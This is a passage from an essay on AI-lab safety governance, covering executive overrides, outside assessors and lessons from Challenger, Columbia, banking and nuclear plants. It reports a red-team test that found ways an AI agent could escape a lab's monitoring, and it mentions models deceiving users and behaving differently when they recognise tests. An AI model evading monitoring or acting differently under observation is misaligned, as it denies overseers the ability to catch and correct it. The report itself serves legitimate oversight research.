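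A careful reader might guess that something was wrong, but wouldn't learn that an override had happened. An employee who wants to report the chief executive might also be deterred from talking to the assessors. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before discussing anything of substance.

OpenAI can't demand that Apollo Research redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits in public as essential. Transluce will likewise report which access requests OpenAI declined. These rights make it harder for a company to present a restricted review as a complete one. They help less with an override, because the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could count as confidential.

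The most useful term may be that Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), where it can also take disputes over access or redactions. The SSC can halt a release, but until now it has depended heavily on management for its information. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its users, the public might not hear of it, but the SSC would. The committee would need the findings in time to stop the release, and a six-week project that starts in December won't finish until about mid-January.

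Outside assessors can change what a company does without any formal power. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test in which two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, looked for ways that an AI agent could escape OpenAI's monitoring. They found several, and also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. The company now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But fixing a monitor is much easier to accept than giving up a launch, and after July OpenAI had its own reasons to close the gap.

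### How far publicity can replace a veto

An override costs the chief executive more if people find out about it. In the simple model used earlier, a chief executive who would lose $20 million from resignations and bad press accepts a halt costing up to $75 million. If the override has only a one in five chance of becoming known, the expected loss drops to $4 million and the limit to $55 million. At $10 million a week, the longest halt the chief executive would accept falls from seven and a half weeks to five and a half. If the scandal were three times as damaging, the chance of discovery would still have to be at least one in three to bring the limit back to $75 million.

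Assessors raise that chance less than their access might suggest, because their assignments at OpenAI concern models, tests and monitors. None of the four is publicly assigned to check whether executives followed the SAG's advice. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed to notice a disputed decision because they can see more of the company's ordinary work.

People also have to care about what they learn. Technical reports can get attention. NPR reported that a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own model development led some people in the field to call for new regulation. But such reports might get less attention if they came out every month, or if the company could answer each one with a plausible reason for going ahead.

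A veto blocks a launch without relying on anyone outside the company to notice or care. Publicity often comes after the launch, when the harm may already be done. Publicity can still discourage the next override, and it may discourage the current one if the chief executive expects to be found out.

A developer could show its assessors every recommendation from its safety committee and let them publish only whether the chief executive followed the committee's advice on each launch. This would not reveal model weights or security flaws. But it might make the committee more cautious about objecting, since any objection could become a news story and its members would still have to work with the chief executive.

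## Evidence from spaceflight and banking on who may overrule safety officers

AI developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023, and no clear case of an executive openly overruling a safety committee has become public. Spaceflight, banking and nuclear power have much longer records. Those records are relevant to two premises of the argument against overrides: that anyone who can overrule a halt will do so once the losses from halting are large enough, and that advisers who expect to be overruled soften their advice.

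### How Thiokol changed its mind about Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed their production. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used participants' testimony to reconstruct the events of the evening before the launch.

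At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time on January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah met to discuss a forecast of temperatures well below freezing at the launch site in Florida. Cold hardens an O-ring, so it seals more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F and soot had blown past the main seal.

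Thiokol raised the problem on a call with Marshall at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and wanted to warn the managers above Marshall. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought the call had only raised questions that needed looking into. He later confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter higher.

A second call began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol executive who signed its flight documents, said he couldn't recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection.

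Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, which worked for a while. But Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He also objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and thought the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes, but stayed off for thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Four executives then made the decision. Boisjoly recalled that Jerald Mason, who led the discussion, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund agreed to the launch. The executives reasoned that the main O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that if it did fail, a second O-ring would seal the joint.

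Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, he and his colleagues had slipped into trying to prove the booster would fail, but "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Under the usual burden of proof, the same inconclusive data would have stopped the launch. OpenAI reasoned in a similar way about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy.

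The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer. Mulloy denied telling them to reconsider, and Mason said the comments from Marshall hadn't much affected his thinking. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had broken no rules and that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal. These accounts are partly compatible, because years of accepting damage would have made the engineers' warning seem less urgent to NASA.

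### The people who never heard the objection

NASA's most senior decision-makers didn't know about the engineers' objection, so they weren't the ones who overruled it. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about bad weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy didn't mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his level. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of NASA's spaceflight office all testified that they hadn't known about the objection. The launch director said that if he had known, he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F.

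Aldrich and the head of the spaceflight office had missed earlier warnings too. In July 1985, after one of the seals failed on a flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. Mulloy waived it six times in a row, and neither official knew it existed. Marshall also didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the anomaly reports Aldrich received left it out.

Safety staff might have passed on the warning, but no one invited them to the call. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. The chief engineer at NASA headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

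### Why Columbia's investigators wanted an independent authority

After the Challenger accident, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. In February 2003, a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam strike. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but they found this wasn't true in practice. The safety office created after Challenger lacked direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. Government auditors had pointed this out in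 1990, but NASA hadn't changed it.

In 2002 an outside task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of "three keys" for certifying a flight, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. The safety office could then have stopped any launch. The investigators thought the proposal was imperfect but agreed that an independent safety function needed the power to shut down launch preparations.

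The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also recommended a Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. Board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the text Spaceflight Now published, the authority would set technical standards, have the sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

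Many of these powers apply long before launch day. If such an authority had existed in 1985, Mulloy would have had to ask it for his waivers, and it could have classified the O-ring damage as an anomaly. Managers under pressure to launch would have had fewer ways to make the problem look routine.

### What NASA built and how it changed it

NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests and reviews. It also created an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, who gave selected engineers formal responsibility for particular systems and their technical standards. The task group that checked NASA's preparations for flying again thought the agency had met the intent of the investigators' management recommendations, according to the report published by SpaceRef.

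NASA changed the arrangement in 2006 under a new administrator, Michael Griffin. Technical authority now ran mainly through the engineering departments at its field centres, with separate lines for safety and crew health. This put the authority closer to engineers who knew the hardware, but also to centres that got their work from the programmes. If the technical authority and a programme manager couldn't agree, the dispute could go up to the administrator, who had the final say.

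Griffin used that power in June 2006. At the review before a flight of the shuttle Discovery, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching. They wanted NASA to redesign part of the fuel tank that could still shed foam. Griffin approved the launch, partly because further delay would leave less time for the flights needed to finish the International Space Station before the shuttle retired. He also reasoned that the crew could take refuge on the station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor said publicly that they didn't think the crew's lives were at risk, and they didn't appeal. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely.

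Griffin had a schedule to meet when he overrode the two officials, as critics of overrides would predict. But the process was much better than the one behind the Challenger decision, because the officials didn't soften their advice, Griffin heard it in person, and the public knew about it before the launch. Discovery's safe return is weak evidence that he was right, since a launch with a 5% chance of disaster would still succeed 19 times out of 20.

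### Risk officers in the 2008 banking crisis

Researchers can compare many banks that went through the same crisis, which they can't do with two shuttle accidents. Chief risk officers at large banks monitor how much the whole business could lose. Some report to the chief executive and others directly to the board.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, studied several hundred US banks in 2007 and 2008. Returns to shareholders who held their shares throughout the crisis and return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) were both significantly higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board than at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. In most cases, higher returns meant smaller losses. Conventional signs of good governance, such as independent directors,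 mostly had no clear link to performance or were associated with worse performance.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored more than 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. The score covered whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They measured risk mainly by how far a company's shares fell on its worst 5% of trading days. During the financial crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had smaller falls on those days, fewer bad loans and better returns. The link between stronger risk management and smaller falls also held from 1995 to 2010.

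Neither study proves that a powerful risk officer made a bank safer, because cautious banks may be more likely to appoint one. Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 20% in a crisis and 50 bold ones each lose 40%. Forty of the cautious banks have powerful risk officers, but only ten of the bold ones do. Even if the officers have no effect, banks with powerful officers lose 24% on average and the others lose 36%, a 12-point gap that a researcher could easily attribute to the officers.

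Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this problem, partly by comparing each company with itself over time. That removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, but it doesn't help if a company appoints a strong risk officer in the same year that its directors become more cautious. Other research suggests that banks' attitudes to risk do last. In *This Time Is the Same* (2012), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz found that banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again a decade later.

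*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), a later study of 157 large US banks, found, however, that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to make more use of new, risky derivatives. It suggests that this happened because risk officers often saw their job as increasing shareholders' returns, and because traders became less careful once someone else was responsible for risk. The study didn't examine whom the risk officers reported to, so it doesn't directly contradict Aebi and colleagues, but it gives good reason to doubt that creating a safety post is enough. Heron's testers might likewise check less carefully if they knew that a committee would review their work.

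The bank studies would be limited evidence for AI developers even if the effects were causal. They mostly measure losses to the bank and its shareholders, not harm to outsiders. They also looked at risk officers' position in the company but not at whether those officers had a veto.

### Robinson's proposal to copy nuclear plants

In October 2026, David Robinson announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had quit OpenAI's safety team after three and a half years at the company. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework.

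Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*), but that its failures were becoming more dangerous as its models improved. He called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that one person's mistake wouldn't be enough to cause a disaster. He thought his former colleagues were smart and well-meaning, and blamed the summer's incidents on how quickly and flexibly people at the company worked. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

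OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These steps would add layers of protection, but they wouldn't change who can overrule an objection.

American nuclear plants have firmer rules on that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the staff who check a plant's quality to have enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. It also individually licenses control room operators, who have the authority to shut down the reactor. If a plant breaches an operating limit set by its licence, the company must shut down the reactor or take the specified corrective action within a fixed time.

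A chief executive who thinks a limit is too strict has to ask the regulator to change it or grant an exception. In an emergency, staff can depart from the licence if they need to do so immediately to protect the public and a senior licensed operator approves. OpenAI's clause allowing decisions without its safety committee has no such conditions.

Nuclear regulators can yield to plant owners too. In 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and the commission agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that corrosion had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The commission's own inspector general concluded that it had allowed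 the delay largely to save the owner money.

AI companies now exert such pressure themselves, because they want electricity for their data centres. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that they are pushing for faster nuclear construction, although a plant often takes ten to twenty years to develop.

### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about the burden of proof carries over best. After an inconclusive test, Heron's launch is delayed if its developer requires evidence that the model is safe, but goes ahead if the safety committee has to prove that it is dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 rules put the burden of proof on the company. But as the Challenger call shows, people under pressure can reverse that burden in one evening without changing any written rule.

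Senior decision-makers should also learn of an objection even if the person who raised it has since backed down. NASA's senior managers might have stopped the Challenger launch if they had known that Thiokol had first recommended against it. An AI developer could send its directors the committee's original recommendation, any later version, and the reasons for the change. This would take little effort and wouldn't require giving the committee a veto.

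The Columbia investigators' recommendations on funding and waivers also apply well to AI companies, because the executives who approve models control the safety budget at OpenAI and propose changes to the rules at Anthropic. A developer's board could set the safety budget, and someone with no responsibility for launches could decide whether a new version needs a full review.

### Where the comparison breaks down

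Regulators can order nuclear plants and banks to change their practices, but no American regulator has to approve a new AI model before its release. Japan Today reported that AI executives at a White House meeting, held around the time Robinson's essay appeared, committed to internal controls and outside analysts instead of government rules. NASA is a closer parallel to AI developers than nuclear plants or banks are, because it largely judged for itself whether the shuttle was safe to fly.

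Decades of experience with similar plants have also taught nuclear engineers a great deal about how often pumps and valves fail. The shuttle's record was much shorter. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had flown it successfully 24 times. But if each flight had carried the same independent risk, 24 successes couldn't have ruled out a failure rate of about 12% with 95% confidence.

Heron's developer can run thousands of tests, but each new model may behave differently from the last, so an older model's record is a weaker guide to the next one than a reactor's is. A booster rocket can't recognise a test, but Robinson also warned that models are getting better at doing so and may behave differently in real use. A safety officer at a nuclear plant can often point to a measured limit, while an AI safety committee may have to defend a judgment about a danger nobody has seen yet.

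Delay probably also hurts an AI developer's market position more than a reactor operator's. An operator that shuts down a reactor for a month loses that month's sales, but its customers will usually still need its electricity afterwards. After a similar delay, some of Heron's customers may have gone to a rival.
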